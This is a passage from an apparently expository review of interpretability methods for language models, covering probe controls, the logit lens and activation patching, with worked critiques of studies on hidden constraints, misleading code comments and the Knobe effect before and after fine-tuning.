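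Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they are a poor match for the real task. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its method gets the labels by prompting the language model instead of using a probe, and it still scored 74% on random parts of speech, against 94% on real ones.

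A random-label control would not show whether a probe had found a hidden constraint or just the phrasing of the prompts. The control works for parts of speech because the same words appear in training and testing, so a probe can score well by memorising them. Scenarios don't recur, so if all the prompts had random labels, no probe could predict the labels for a new scenario, and control accuracy would be about 50%. Selectivity for Qwen3-14B would be high, at 44.5 points, whichever of the two the probe had found.

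A useful control has to account for the wording of the prompts. A simple one is to train the same kind of classifier on word counts from the prompts, without a language model. If that classifier's accuracy is close to 94.5%, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model represents the constraint.

The strongest control would use the cleaner pairs that Li, Zhang and colleagues built, in which changing "couch" to "lamp" alone removes the constraint. A researcher could add a third version with an equally small edit that leaves the constraint in place, such as "couch" to "wardrobe". A probe that tracks the constraint should change its output for the lamp but not for the wardrobe. A probe that passes this test might still have learned only which objects are heavy, so the researcher should also test it on a different family of constraints, such as objects that have to be at the destination.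 Li, Zhang and colleagues call probing on their pairs a natural next step.

Passing all of these tests would show that the hidden state differs depending on whether the constraint applies, but not that this difference affects the model's output.

### Why a weak correlation does not show disuse

Li, Krishnan and Padman looked for signs that the model uses the information the probe reads, with what they call a routing check. For each prompt they took the probe's score, which measures how strongly the hidden state points towards "active". They also took the model's gap between the right answer and the tempting one. They calculated *Spearman's correlation*, which compares how the two measures rank the prompts. A value of 1 means both give the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

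At the layers with the best probes, the correlations were 0.125 for Qwen3-14B and 0.224 for GPT-OSS-20B. Both are below the preset threshold of 0.30, which the paper interprets as evidence that the models represent the constraint but hardly use it when answering. The paper also describes the highest correlations at any layer as below the threshold, although the one for GPT-OSS-20B is 0.302, just above it.

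A simple invented model shows how a constraint can affect every answer and still produce a correlation this low. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers:

- The first is c + d, where c is +1 if the car has to be there and −1 if it doesn't, and d is the pull of the distance towards driving.
- The second is d alone.

The best probe subtracts the second number from the first and recovers c perfectly. Now suppose that the model's preference for "drive" equals the first number. The constraint then shifts every answer by 2 nats. But if d varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 4 nats, the correlation between the probe's score and the preference for "drive" is only

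1 / √(1² + 4²) ≈ 0.24

The correlation is low because distance varies so much and the probe was built to ignore it. The same is likely true of real prompts, since distance shifted the answers of all seven models in the sweeps described earlier.

The choice of prompts can lower the correlation further. The right answer is "drive" when the constraint is active and "walk" when it is removed. If the analysis pools both versions and measures each gap as the right answer minus the wrong one, a model that used the constraint perfectly would have large positive gaps at both ends of the probe's scale, and the correlation could be zero. Using only prompts where the constraint is active avoids this, but the probe's scores then vary much less, which also tends to weaken the correlation.

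In the invented example, the two kinds of prompt differ on average only in the first number, yet the probe gives weight to both numbers. The weights of a linear classifier also cancel noise, so they need not point along the difference between the two classes, as Mehrafarin and Konstas note about their own probes. The direction that best predicts the label may not be the one that later layers use.

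Mehrafarin and Konstas also report a case where a probe found almost nothing in hidden states that could still be used to change answers. They copied hidden states from a model's written reasoning into a run where it had to answer at once, and labelled each state by whether the resulting answer was right. Probes trained to predict these labels worked on nearly all of 25 tasks. The exception was a causal-judgement task in Qwen 2.5 7B, where the probe scored 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. But when they built a separate direction for each question from the same states and turned the model's hidden state towards it, accuracy on that task rose from 56% to 86%.

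Averaging the directions over each task removed the benefit. Across all 25 tasks, the averaged directions left accuracy at 46% in Llama 3.1 8B and lowered it from 52% to 50% in Qwen 2.5 7B. A probe fitted to many questions also has a single direction, so it may miss something that matters differently for each question. Mehrafarin and Konstas used the answer key to sort the states, and the directions may carry the answers themselves, so the 86% doesn't measure what the model could have worked out on its own.

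### "Can you pass the salt?" in a small model

Probes are one of several ways to read hidden states. An exploratory forum post applied three others to indirect requests in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. The forum's automatic filter rejected the post under a rule against text written with the help of language models, so it deserves even more caution than most informal work. It is still useful because it shows how much each method can establish.

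The author compared requests such as "Can you pass the salt?" with genuine questions about ability in the same form, such as "Can you lift this rock?" The post also pairs "Can you close the window?" with "Can you touch the ceiling?", and "Can you open the door?" with "Can you run a mile?"

The *logit lens* converts a hidden state from a middle layer into token probabilities as if it came from the final layer. This gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if it stopped there. Predictions for the two kinds of question were similar up to about layer 4 and diverged from layer 5. For the rock, the probability of "Yes" reached about 0.43 by layer 8, while for the requests, words like "Sure" and "Please" became more likely. This pattern is plausible and suggests where in the network the predictions separate, but the conversion is designed for final-layer states and can give misleading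 results for earlier ones. The predictions might also differ because of the words "salt" and "rock" themselves.

Attention inspection measures how much weight each position gives to earlier ones. The last token gave relatively more weight to the action and the object in requests, and to "you" in ability questions. The author notes that this fits with ability questions being about the person. However, attention weights show where information comes from, not how it affects the answer. Almost any two sentences with different verbs and objects will also have different weights.

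*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two hidden states point in the same direction, with 1 meaning identical directions. The similarity between the hidden states for requests and ability questions began at about 0.99, fell to about 0.88 in layers 6 to 8, and then rose again. This dip doesn't show what distinguishes the states. A baseline would compare two requests, such as one to pass the salt and one to close the window. If they diverge just as much, the dip isn't evidence of a difference between requests and ability questions.

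One result in the post suggests that wording may affect the comparison. The author repeated the comparison in BLOOM-560m, a small multilingual model, and measured how far its predictions for the two kinds of question differed. The difference was 0.021 in plain English but 0.095 when the questions mixed Chinese and English. The author suggests that the mixed-language pairs were easier to separate because they shared less wording, so the larger difference probably doesn't mean the model had become four times better at recognising requests.

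In the only causal experiment, copying hidden states between the two kinds of question changed GPT-2's output most at layer 5. The questions also differ in topic (salt versus rocks), so the copied state carries the topic as well as the type of question. A better pair would keep the question the same and change only the situation. For example, "Can you lift this rock?" is a question about ability when a physiotherapist asks it, but a request when the speaker's foot is trapped under the rock.

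## Copying hidden states from one prompt to another

*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. A researcher runs the model on one prompt (the *donor*), copies a hidden state from that run into a run on another prompt (the *recipient*), and checks whether the answer changes.

### The procedure

1. Run the model on the donor prompt and save the hidden state at one layer and one token position.
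2. Run the model on the recipient prompt and record the log-probability gap, g_recipient.
3. Run the recipient prompt again. At the chosen layer and position, replace the model's hidden state with the saved one, then let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Record the new gap, g_patched.

The effect of the patch is g_patched − g_recipient. This is the indirect effect from mediation analysis, with the recipient as the baseline.

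The donor's own gap, g_donor, shows how much there was to transfer. Dividing the effect by the difference between the two unpatched gaps gives a *recovery score*:

R = (g_patched − g_recipient) / (g_donor − g_recipient)

A score of 0 means the patch left the recipient's gap unchanged, and a score of 1 means it moved the gap to the donor's value. In the invented example from the first section, the gap was −4 for the gift card and −1 for the car wash. Copying one state raised the gift-card gap to −2, so the effect is 2 nats and the recovery score is 2/3.

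The score is unreliable when the two prompts have nearly the same gap before patching. If their gaps differ by only 0.05 nats, a patch that moves the gap by 0.05 nats gets a perfect score even though the answer has barely changed.

### How each choice affects the conclusion

Copying hidden states from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether those states are sufficient to produce the right answer, and copying in the reverse direction tests whether they are necessary for it.

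The donor prompt determines what the patch can transfer. Suppose the recipient is the car-wash question and the donor is the same question plus a sentence saying that the car has to be there. The copied state may reflect that sentence's content, its wording or just the extra length, so a prompt with a filler sentence is a useful second donor. A researcher can also shuffle the donors, so that the car-wash run receives a state from, say, a scenario about moving a couch. If that state shifts the answer toward "drive" just as strongly, the patch probably makes the model more cautious in general.

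The last token is the easiest position to patch, because every prompt has one and the model computes the start of its reply there. Patching other positions requires prompts whose tokens line up. If one prompt has an added sentence stating a constraint, the recipient prompt has no matching tokens, so a researcher can't directly copy over the hidden states from that sentence.

Patching at some combinations of layer and position succeeds whatever the model does in between. If the prompts differ in a single token, copying that token's vector before the first layer turns the recipient prompt into the donor prompt, so the recovery score is 1. Copying the last token's state after the final layer also gives a score of 1, because the model computes its next-token probabilities from that state alone. Patches between these extremes are more informative because they can show where the information is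 at each layer.

A patch can replace the whole state or only part of it. A whole state has thousands of numbers, which may encode the topic, the wording and a partly formed answer as well as the constraint. Yang and colleagues, for example, also copied the output of single attention heads. Another option is to copy only the part of the state that lies along a probe's direction w:

h_new = h_recipient + ((w·h_donor − w·h_recipient) / (w·w)) w

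Copying only the component of the hidden state along the probe's direction gives the recipient the donor's probe score and leaves the rest of its state unchanged. If the answer then changes, the change can be attributed to that component, whereas after copying a whole state, any difference between the two states could be responsible. If the answer doesn't change, the later layers may still use information about the constraint that is encoded along another direction.

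Finally, the researcher has to choose what to measure. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* found that results can vary substantially with the metric and the patching method. An average gap shows how far a preference moved, but not how many answers changed.

### A repair test for hidden constraints

Li, Krishnan and Padman used patching to test whether information from a stated constraint could improve answers to questions that don't state it. In each of 100 scenarios, they copied the last-token hidden state from the version that states the constraint into the active version and, separately, into the removed version.

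Each model was patched at the layer where its probe performed best, which was layer 27 in Qwen3-14B, about two thirds of the way through, and layer 20 in GPT-OSS-20B, about five sixths of the way through. A positive gap means the model favors the right answer for that version of the question.

| Model | Recipient | Gap before | Gap after | Change | Right answer before | Right answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
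| Qwen3-14B | Active | +1.40 | +7.78 | +6.38 | 80% | 99.96% |
| Qwen3-14B | Removed | +1.66 | +0.82 | −0.84 | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Active | +0.49 | +0.42 | −0.07 | 62% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Removed | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.03 | 51% | 52% |

The percentages are the average gaps converted into probabilities, counting only the right answer and the tempting one. They are not the model's accuracy or its average probability across scenarios. In Qwen3-14B, the patch raised the odds of the right answer on active questions from about 4:1 to about 2,400:1.

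Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that hidden-constraint failures are a routing problem, meaning that the models encode the constraint but don't reliably pass it on to the decision. On their account, Qwen3-14B can use the constraint when the patch supplies it, while the later layers of GPT-OSS-20B do not read it at all.

### Did the patch correct any errors?

Qwen3-14B's average gap was positive before the patch, so on average the model already preferred the right answer. When it wrote out its answers, it got 76% of the active questions right, so a repair only matters for the other 24%. Li, Krishnan and Padman report average gaps, not how many wrong answers the patch reversed, and very different results could produce the same averages.

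Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap is +3.5 in 76 scenarios and −5.25 in the other 24, which gives an average of +1.40. Two different patches could each raise that average to +7.78. One adds 6.38 nats in every scenario and corrects all 24 errors. The other adds 8.4 nats only in the 76 scenarios the model already got right, so it corrects none.

Such a large shift probably reversed at least some errors. But "repair" seems to refer to the number of errors reversed, and the average can't show whether that number was two or twenty.

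### The constraint or the finished answer?

By layer 27, the last token's state may already contain a decision. Copying that state from a prompt that spells out the constraint could then transfer the answer "drive" without the reason for driving. The model would answer the second prompt correctly, but the experiment would not show how it handles constraints.

The removed versions provide some evidence that the copied state does not impose the donor's answer on every prompt. For a gift card, the right answer is to walk, while the donor favours driving. If the patch had pushed towards "drive" as strongly as in the active versions, the gap would have fallen from +1.66 to −4.72, and the probability of the right answer from 84% to less than 1%. Instead, the gap fell by 0.84 nats, and the right answer remained more likely on average.

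The same result also gives some reason to doubt that the patch transferred the constraint. A state that encodes "the car has to be there" should also favour driving when the errand is to buy a gift card. The small change would make sense if later layers combined the copied state with the errand, which is still available from earlier tokens. This is possible because about a third of the network comes after layer 27. But those layers could equally have used the errand to override a copied answer.

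The removed prompts also differ from the donors in more than the constraint. Li, Zhang and colleagues found few close matches when they audited pairs from the benchmark that supplied these scenarios. If some removed prompts offered different options from their donors, a copied answer would have had little effect on them. The average could also come from large shifts in a few scenarios. A full shift of 6.38 nats in 13 scenarios and none in the other 87 would lower the average gap by about 0.83 nats.

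The published figures come from copying hidden states at one layer and one position, using donor prompts that match the recipient's scenario. Shuffling the donors would show whether the effect is specific to the scenario, but it would not separate the effect of the constraint from that of the answer, because both change with the scenario.

To separate them, a researcher needs a donor whose answer differs from the one its underlying information would produce in the recipient. Yang and colleagues built prompts like this for their pattern task. In a simplified version, the model sees a complete pattern and has to finish a second one:

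| | Complete pattern | Unfinished pattern | Rule | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | cat dog cat | sun pen | Repeat the first word | sun |
| Donor | dog cat cat | pen sun | Repeat the second word | sun |

Both prompts have the same correct answer, but under different rules. If the copied state carries the word "sun", the recipient's answer stays the same. If it carries the rule "repeat the second word", the recipient's answer changes to "pen", which is wrong for both original prompts. Yang and colleagues also built prompts that keep the rule and change the word.

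In Llama3-70B, patching the hidden state at the last token transferred the abstract rule in the middle layers and the specific answer word in later layers. The repair test used a different task and model, but this result is a reason to suspect that a late state in that test also carried an answer.

A similar donor prompt for the car wash question could ask whether to cycle or drive to a shop 3 km away to return a hired bicycle. The right answer is to cycle, because the bicycle has to be there. If copying the donor's hidden state made the model favour "drive" for the car wash, the patch would have transferred the need to bring the object rather than the donor's answer, which was to cycle.

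### What the patch suggests about routing

For Qwen3-14B, the patch does not clearly support the routing explanation. If the layers after 27 ignored the constraint, supplying it at layer 27 would change nothing, but the gap changed by more than 6 nats. If the copied constraint caused the change, the later layers do use the constraint, and the problem is more likely that the unpatched state encodes it too weakly. If a copied answer caused the change, the experiment gives no evidence about where the constraint gets lost.

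The probe's high accuracy doesn't rule out a weak encoding. Suppose a number in the hidden state is always +0.1 when the constraint applies and −0.1 when it doesn't. A probe could read it perfectly, even if later layers need a value near 1 to change the answer much.

Researchers could check this by comparing the probe's scores on the donor and recipient states. If the donor scores much higher, the patch may have worked by strengthening the constraint. If the scores are about equal, something else in the copied state must have changed the answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman attribute the effect to the constraint direction, but they replaced the entire state, so any part of it could be responsible.

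### Why copying changed nothing in GPT-OSS-20B

Li, Krishnan and Padman describe GPT-OSS-20B as a clear routing failure because a probe can decode the constraint at layer 20, but copying the state there moved the gap by only 0.07 nats. However, stating the constraint in the prompt raised the model's accuracy from 76.5% to 94.1%, almost the same improvement as in Qwen3-14B, so the model can use a stated constraint. The null result shows only that copying one layer-20 state at the end of the prompt did not reproduce this benefit.

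The experiment may have measured the preference between "walk" and "drive" too early. GPT-OSS-20B normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, so neither word is a likely next token immediately after the prompt.

The gaps before patching fit this explanation. When GPT-OSS-20B wrote out its answers, it got 87% of the removed questions right, but its average gap on them was +0.05, almost even. It can show a stronger preference when the prompt requires an immediate answer. With the "Final:" marker that Li, Zhang and colleagues used, it favoured "walk" on all six phrasings of the car-wash question, by an average of at least 2.2 nats. Those experiments used different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

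The published results give the recipient's gap before and after the patch, but not the donor's gap, which would help settle the matter. If stating the constraint barely changes the gap at the end of the prompt, a patch has almost nothing to transfer. The donor's gap seems likely to be small, because only a few layers follow layer 20 and they receive the donor's entire state at the token where the experimenters read the gap. The patched gap should therefore usually be close to the donor's.

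Even if the donor's gap is large, a single-layer patch could miss the effect. The last few layers might get the constraint directly from the added sentence, which is absent from the recipient. Li, Krishnan and Padman acknowledge that patching several layers might work even though their single-layer patch failed.

It is also unclear how large an effect the test could have missed. Li, Krishnan and Padman say the changes in GPT-OSS-20B fall within a noise floor of about 3 nats. If 3 nats is the variation between scenarios, the average over 100 scenarios has a standard error of about 0.3 nats, and the test rules out an average effect anywhere near as large as the one in Qwen3-14B. If it is the uncertainty in the average itself, the test could have missed an effect of 2 nats. If the same floor applies to Qwen3-14B, the drop of 0.84 nats on that model's removed questions could then be noise too.

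### Misleading comments in code

*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) reports a more complete patching experiment on a related problem. It studies how models respond when a comment or name in a program conflicts with what the code does. Like the short distance in the car-wash question, the misleading comment is a prominent cue that favours the wrong answer. Unlike a hidden constraint, the information that decides the answer is in the prompt, because the code determines the output.

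The researchers wrote 45 short Python functions, each in three versions. In the aligned version, the cue and the code agree. For example, the cue mentions even numbers, and the code checks that the remainder after division by two is 0. The second version changes "even" to "odd" in the cue, and the third changes 0 to 1 in the code. Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters then predicted each function's output.

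| Model | Correct when cue and code agree | Correct after changing the cue | Correct after changing the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8% | 35.6% | 33.3% |

Many of the wrong answers matched the misleading cue, so the models were not simply confused by unusual code. Abdelsalam and colleagues kept only pairs that misled at least one of the four models, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to how often such cues mislead models in practice.

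Their prompt pairs are much better suited to patching than the hidden-constraint prompts. Each edit changes one or two places and keeps the number of tokens the same in all four models, so every token has a counterpart in the other version. They copied states in both directions between the aligned and conflicting versions, at every layer, starting from the first changed token. This produced 720 combinations of model, pair and direction.

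They grouped the positions into the changed words, the last token, and any token in between with a recovery score of at least 0.3, which they called a *carrier token*. For each group they recorded the highest score at any layer:

| Position | Layer with the highest recovery (median) | Highest recovery (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed words | About 2 | 1.01 |
| Carrier tokens | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| Last token | 23–26 | 1.00 |

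The two scores near 1 are not very informative about these particular models, because the experiment's design almost guarantees that patches succeed at the changed words in early layers and at the last token in late layers. The carrier tokens are more informative because they show that the effect of the edit passes partly through a few specific words in the middle layers. Half of the runs had at most one carrier token, although the average was 3.67.

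In one example with Qwen2.5 7B, the edit changed "even" to "odd" in the cue. Recovery was high at the changed word in the early layers, then at the 0 in the code, and finally at the last token. The cue therefore influenced the answer partly through the hidden state at that 0. This result narrows the search for the attention heads that combine the cue with the number, which Abdelsalam and colleagues did not identify.

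The score of 0.52 for carrier tokens is partly a result of selection, since it includes only tokens that scored at least 0.3, each at its best layer. The order of the stages is more reliable because it was the same in both patching directions and similar with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5.

A sweep like this would make the Qwen3-14B result much easier to interpret. In the code study, carrier tokens had their strongest effect about a third of the way through the models, and the last token had its strongest effect about four fifths of the way through. Layer 27 of Qwen3-14B lies between these points, so we can't tell from its depth alone whether the last token's state holds a finished answer. Patching the last token at every layer would show the first layer at which it can change the recipient's answer. Using donors like the hired bicycle at each layer would also show at which layer the state stops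 carrying the requirement and starts carrying the answer.

The code study also excluded pairs whose donor and recipient gaps differed by less than 0.1 logits before patching, and its main results use that threshold. The same check would show whether GPT-OSS-20B's null result was informative or whether there was nothing to transfer. Like the repair test, the code study measures movement between two chosen answers, even when the model would have given a third. A high recovery score therefore does not mean that patching corrected many predictions.

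### Patching text that the model has written

Abdelsalam and colleagues also asked the models to write tests for the functions, each stating an input and the output that the function should return. Conflicts between cue and code lowered the share of correct tests by 18.5 to 43.9 percentage points, and many of the incorrect tests again followed the misleading cue.

For patching, they stopped each test just before the expected output and measured which of two values the model preferred there. Carrier tokens in the original prompt had their strongest effect around layers 8 to 10, and those in the part of the test the model had already written had theirs around layers 11 to 13. Median recovery was about 0.54 for both groups.

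This design avoids the main problem with the GPT-OSS-20B test because it measures the preference just before the model answers. A researcher could apply it to hidden constraints by letting the model write its reasoning, stopping it just before the answer, and patching tokens in both the prompt and the trace. The donor and recipient runs would need the same trace for their tokens to line up. However, a trace that argues for walking might determine the answer by itself, so patching the prompt could have no effect whether or not the model had used the constraint while writing the trace.

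## Copying hidden states between a model and its fine-tuned version

Patching can also help locate where fine-tuning changed a model. The researcher gives two versions of the model the same prompt and copies a hidden state from one, usually the *pretrained* version, into the other. Because the prompt is the same, any difference between their hidden states comes from training. *Weight Patching* (2026) calls this cross-model activation patching, as distinct from running one model on two prompts.

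### What the design assumes

Copying pretrained states into the fine-tuned model tests whether the fine-tuned states are necessary for a behavior, and copying fine-tuned states into the pretrained model tests whether they are sufficient. The outcome can again be a log-probability gap. For example, *Alignment is Localized* (2025) patched one layer at a time between a pretrained model and a version trained on human preferences, and measured the gap between a better and a worse response.

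A hidden state after one layer also contains what the earlier layers added, so "patching one layer" is a slightly misleading description. Suppose a researcher replaces the fine-tuned model's hidden states after layer 11 with the pretrained model's at every token position. The result is a hybrid with the first 11 layers of the pretrained model and the later layers of the fine-tuned one. Researchers also build such hybrids directly, a technique called *model stitching*. If the behaviour disappears in the hybrid, it depended on some change in those 11 layers, but not necessarily on a change in layer 11. To test layer 11 alone, the researcher would copy only that layer's attention and MLP outputs.

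The design also assumes that the two versions encode information compatibly at the patched site. If fine-tuning changed the direction that represents "this outcome is harmful", the later layers of the fine-tuned model might not detect it in a state copied from the pretrained model. The behaviour would then disappear even though the state contains the information. Compatibility is plausible because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, but it needs testing.

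### An early example: objects in boxes

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* to explain why fine-tuning Llama-7B on arithmetic made it better at tracking what boxes contain. Their prompts listed the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F") and then asked what one box contained. The original model answered 66% correctly, while two fine-tuned versions answered 82% correctly.

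Prakash and colleagues sorted the attention heads involved in the task by function. One group fetches the name of the object once other heads have located it. Copying this group's outputs from either fine-tuned model into Llama-7B raised that model's accuracy to the fine-tuned level. They note that the outputs might not have been compatible, since the fine-tuned models could have encoded the information quite differently.

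The patch's success here is evidence that the two models' hidden states are compatible, because incompatible states would be unlikely to make a model better at naming the right object. A patch that removes a behaviour doesn't provide this evidence, because damaging the model can also remove a behaviour. The main study of a judgement task relies on patches that remove a behaviour.

### The Knobe effect

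In a story by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, a company chairman hears that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. He replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. A second version replaces "harm" with "help".

In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story about a chairman who harms or helps the environment. Of those who read the harm version, 82% said that he harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read the help version said that he helped it intentionally. A story about a lieutenant and his soldiers produced a similar split, 77% against 30%. This asymmetry is called the *Knobe effect*. Across both stories, participants on average gave the harmful agent 4.8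 out of 6 for blame and the helpful agent 1.4 out of 6 for praise. Knobe thought this difference might explain their judgements about intention.

Language models don't always reproduce this pattern. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), GPT-3.5 assigned the highest level of blame for the harmful side effect in every run, but also the highest level of praise for the helpful one in 99.2% of runs.

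### The asymmetry before and after fine-tuning

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested pretrained and fine-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma on 80 scenarios like Knobe's, half with harmful side effects and half with helpful ones. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing but not caring that it will kill babies. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether he caused the deaths intentionally. Raimondi and colleagues collected 283 ratings per scenario from each model and subtracted the average for helpful side effects from the average for harmful ones.

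They then patched the fine-tuned models with hidden states from the pretrained versions, one layer at a time, and reported the smallest gap across layers.

| | Pretrained: harmful / helpful | Gap | Fine-tuned: harmful / helpful | Gap | Smallest gap after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.59 / 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 / 6.55 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.61 / 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 / 6.39 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
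| Gemma 2 9B | 4.76 / 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 / 6.09 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

For comparison, people rated harmful side effects 7.62 and helpful ones 4.47, a gap of 3.15, in an experiment that Zucchelli and colleagues published in 2019. In that experiment, 22 people rated 20 of the 80 scenarios. Raimondi and colleagues treat the comparison as qualitative, which seems right for such a small sample.

Fine-tuning clearly widened the gap in all three models, as well as in a smaller Llama and two other sizes of Gemma. The gap reached 6.07 in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. The resulting pattern doesn't quite match the human one, because people rated the helpful side effects below the midpoint of the scale, while all three models in the table rated them above 6. Mistral's ratings rose sharply for both kinds of side effect, but the gap opened because they rose more for harm.

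The gaps in the pretrained models may also be small because these models have had little training in following instructions, so their ratings may barely depend on the scenario. Asking them to rate clear accidents and clearly planned acts would show whether their ratings track intention at all. Without that check, a model whose ratings are all about 5 could be mistaken for an unbiased one.

### What the patch removed

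Copying the pretrained model's behaviour perfectly would have left Gemma with a gap of 0.51, not 0.03, so a gap of 0.00 is not a complete success. On the recovery score from the previous section, the patches score 1.18 for Llama, 1.04 for Mistral and 1.14 for Gemma, which means they removed slightly more of the gap than fine-tuning had added.

Choosing the best layer after trying all of them partly explains the near-zero gap, since some layer will come close to zero by luck. The patched model may also have given nearly the same number for every scenario, which would be more worrying. Raimondi and colleagues report the gap after patching but not the two averages behind it, so a model that answered "5" to everything would look the same as one that judged each case carefully and even-handedly. They also chose the layer and measured the gap on the same 80 scenarios. Choosing the layer on half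 of them and measuring the gap on the other half would be fairer.

It is also less clear where the effect arises than Raimondi and colleagues suggest. They place the asymmetry in the middle-to-late layers because the average hidden states for harmful and helpful scenarios diverge there in the fine-tuned models. But they measured these states at the last token, where the late layers are forming the rating. Since the fine-tuned models rate harmful and helpful scenarios differently, the late states have to differ, wherever the difference began.

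The patches selected for further testing were at layer 11 in Llama, layer 15 in Mistral and layer 19 in Gemma, all around the midpoint or earlier. When the states at every position after layer 11 were replaced with pretrained ones, about two thirds of Llama's fine-tuned layers stayed in place, but the gap was still small. The later layers therefore did not create the asymmetry from pretrained states, and some change in the earlier layers was also needed.

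### Side effects on other answers

As a control, Raimondi and colleagues ran the patched models on four standard tests and found average losses of about 1% or less. Some individual scores changed more. Patched Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 0.559 to 0.461. Its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, rose from 0.534 to 0.593, which offset much of that loss in the average.

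The MMLU scores are revealing because fine-tuning had lowered Mistral's score and raised the other two:

| Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Patched | Share of the training effect reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.634 | 0.681 | 0.644 | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.595 | 0.534 | 0.593 | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.690 | 0.719 | 0.697 | 79% |

The patch moved every model most of the way back to its pretrained score, whether that score was better or worse. This suggests that the patch undid much of the fine-tuning, including the Knobe effect. These scores don't support Raimondi and colleagues' description of the patch as "surgical".

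They also had no control scenarios without a moral element. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) shows why such controls matter. In its pretrained models, between 86% and 100% of attention heads had a larger effect on moral questions than on control questions, which is too many to call them all "moral heads". Instruction tuning changed the size of the effect, but the heads' shares of it stayed nearly the same, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the pretrained and tuned versions. If the Knobe effect works similarly, fine-tuning may have amplified something already present instead of adding a bias at a particular layer.

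### Do the two versions fit together?

In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) tested the compatibility assumption by combining the early and late layers of two versions of a model in all four possible ways. At the first token where the two versions disagreed, he measured how strongly each combination favoured the fine-tuned version's choice.

Across five pairs of models, switching to the fine-tuned late layers added 2.44 logits when the early layers were also fine-tuned, but only 0.76 logits when the early layers were pretrained. The late layers lost about two thirds of their effect when they received pretrained states. This loss did not occur in a Llama model fine-tuned for mathematics, where the late layers added about as much on pretrained states (3.43 logits) as on fine-tuned ones (3.28). Rotating one version's states to align with the other's barely changed the result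 for the five pairs, so a simple change of coordinates does not explain the loss.

The Knobe experiment also fed pretrained states into fine-tuned layers. Fine-tuning could have changed the late layers in a way that contributes heavily to the asymmetry, but the patch would still remove the asymmetry if those layers needed states from the fine-tuned early layers. Zhou used prompts about conversation, formatting and safety, so this dependence may be stronger or weaker for judgements of intention.

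Patching in the reverse direction would be more convincing. If fine-tuned states made a pretrained model rate harmful side effects as more intentional, damage would be an unlikely explanation. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) reports successes of this kind for other behaviours. Giving the pretrained version what the fine-tuned model had stored while processing the prompt was enough to reproduce the conventions and dispositions studied, but most capabilities also required the fine-tuned weights while the model wrote its answer.

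### Is the asymmetry an error?

Philosophers disagree about whether people who show the Knobe effect are making a mistake. *It's the Knobe Effect, Stupid!* distinguishes this question from what causes the effect, but argues that the two are hard to separate.

In both stories, the chairman foresees the side effect and doesn't care about it, so his state of mind seems to be the same. If "intentionally" describes a state of mind, people should give the same answer in both, and their different answers are a mistake caused by their wish to blame him. *Explaining the Knobe effect* defends the view that people are mistaken, but argues that it isn't enough to say that they hold the chairman responsible only for the harm, because that is the same asymmetry and still needs explaining.

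The opposing view is that the ordinary concept of intentional action is partly moral. People use it to decide who is responsible for what, as well as to describe minds. The two chairmen also differ in a relevant way, since one ignores a strong reason not to act and the other ignores nothing that counts against his plan. Knobe later replied to his critics Adams and Steadman that they accept his finding about how people use the word "intentionally". They disagree with him about what this usage reveals.

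On the second view, fine-tuning taught the models to use an English word more as English speakers do, and the patch made them worse at it. The change is then better described as a shift in judgement than as a "repair". A change in how a model interprets "some" between training stages is a similar shift.

Even if the asymmetry is a mistake, closing the gap doesn't make the answers right. The philosopher Alfred Mele once held that side effects are never intentional, though he later withdrew that view. On that view, both ratings should be 0, and a model that rated harm and help equally at 6 would be wrong about both. Correcting the model requires a standard for each answer, which the difference between two averages doesn't provide.

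### A judgement with a right answer

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) applied the method to a task without this problem. The models judged whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. He scored their answers by *sensitivity*, which measures how well they separate true statements from false ones. Zero means no separation, a negative score means the model leans towards "true" more for the false statements than for the true ones, and the maximum here was 4.54.

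Before any fine-tuning, probes separated the statements perfectly in both OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, but the models' answers did not, with sensitivities of 0.80 and −0.88. The first stage of fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, improved the answers, raising their sensitivities to 3.36 and 4.54.

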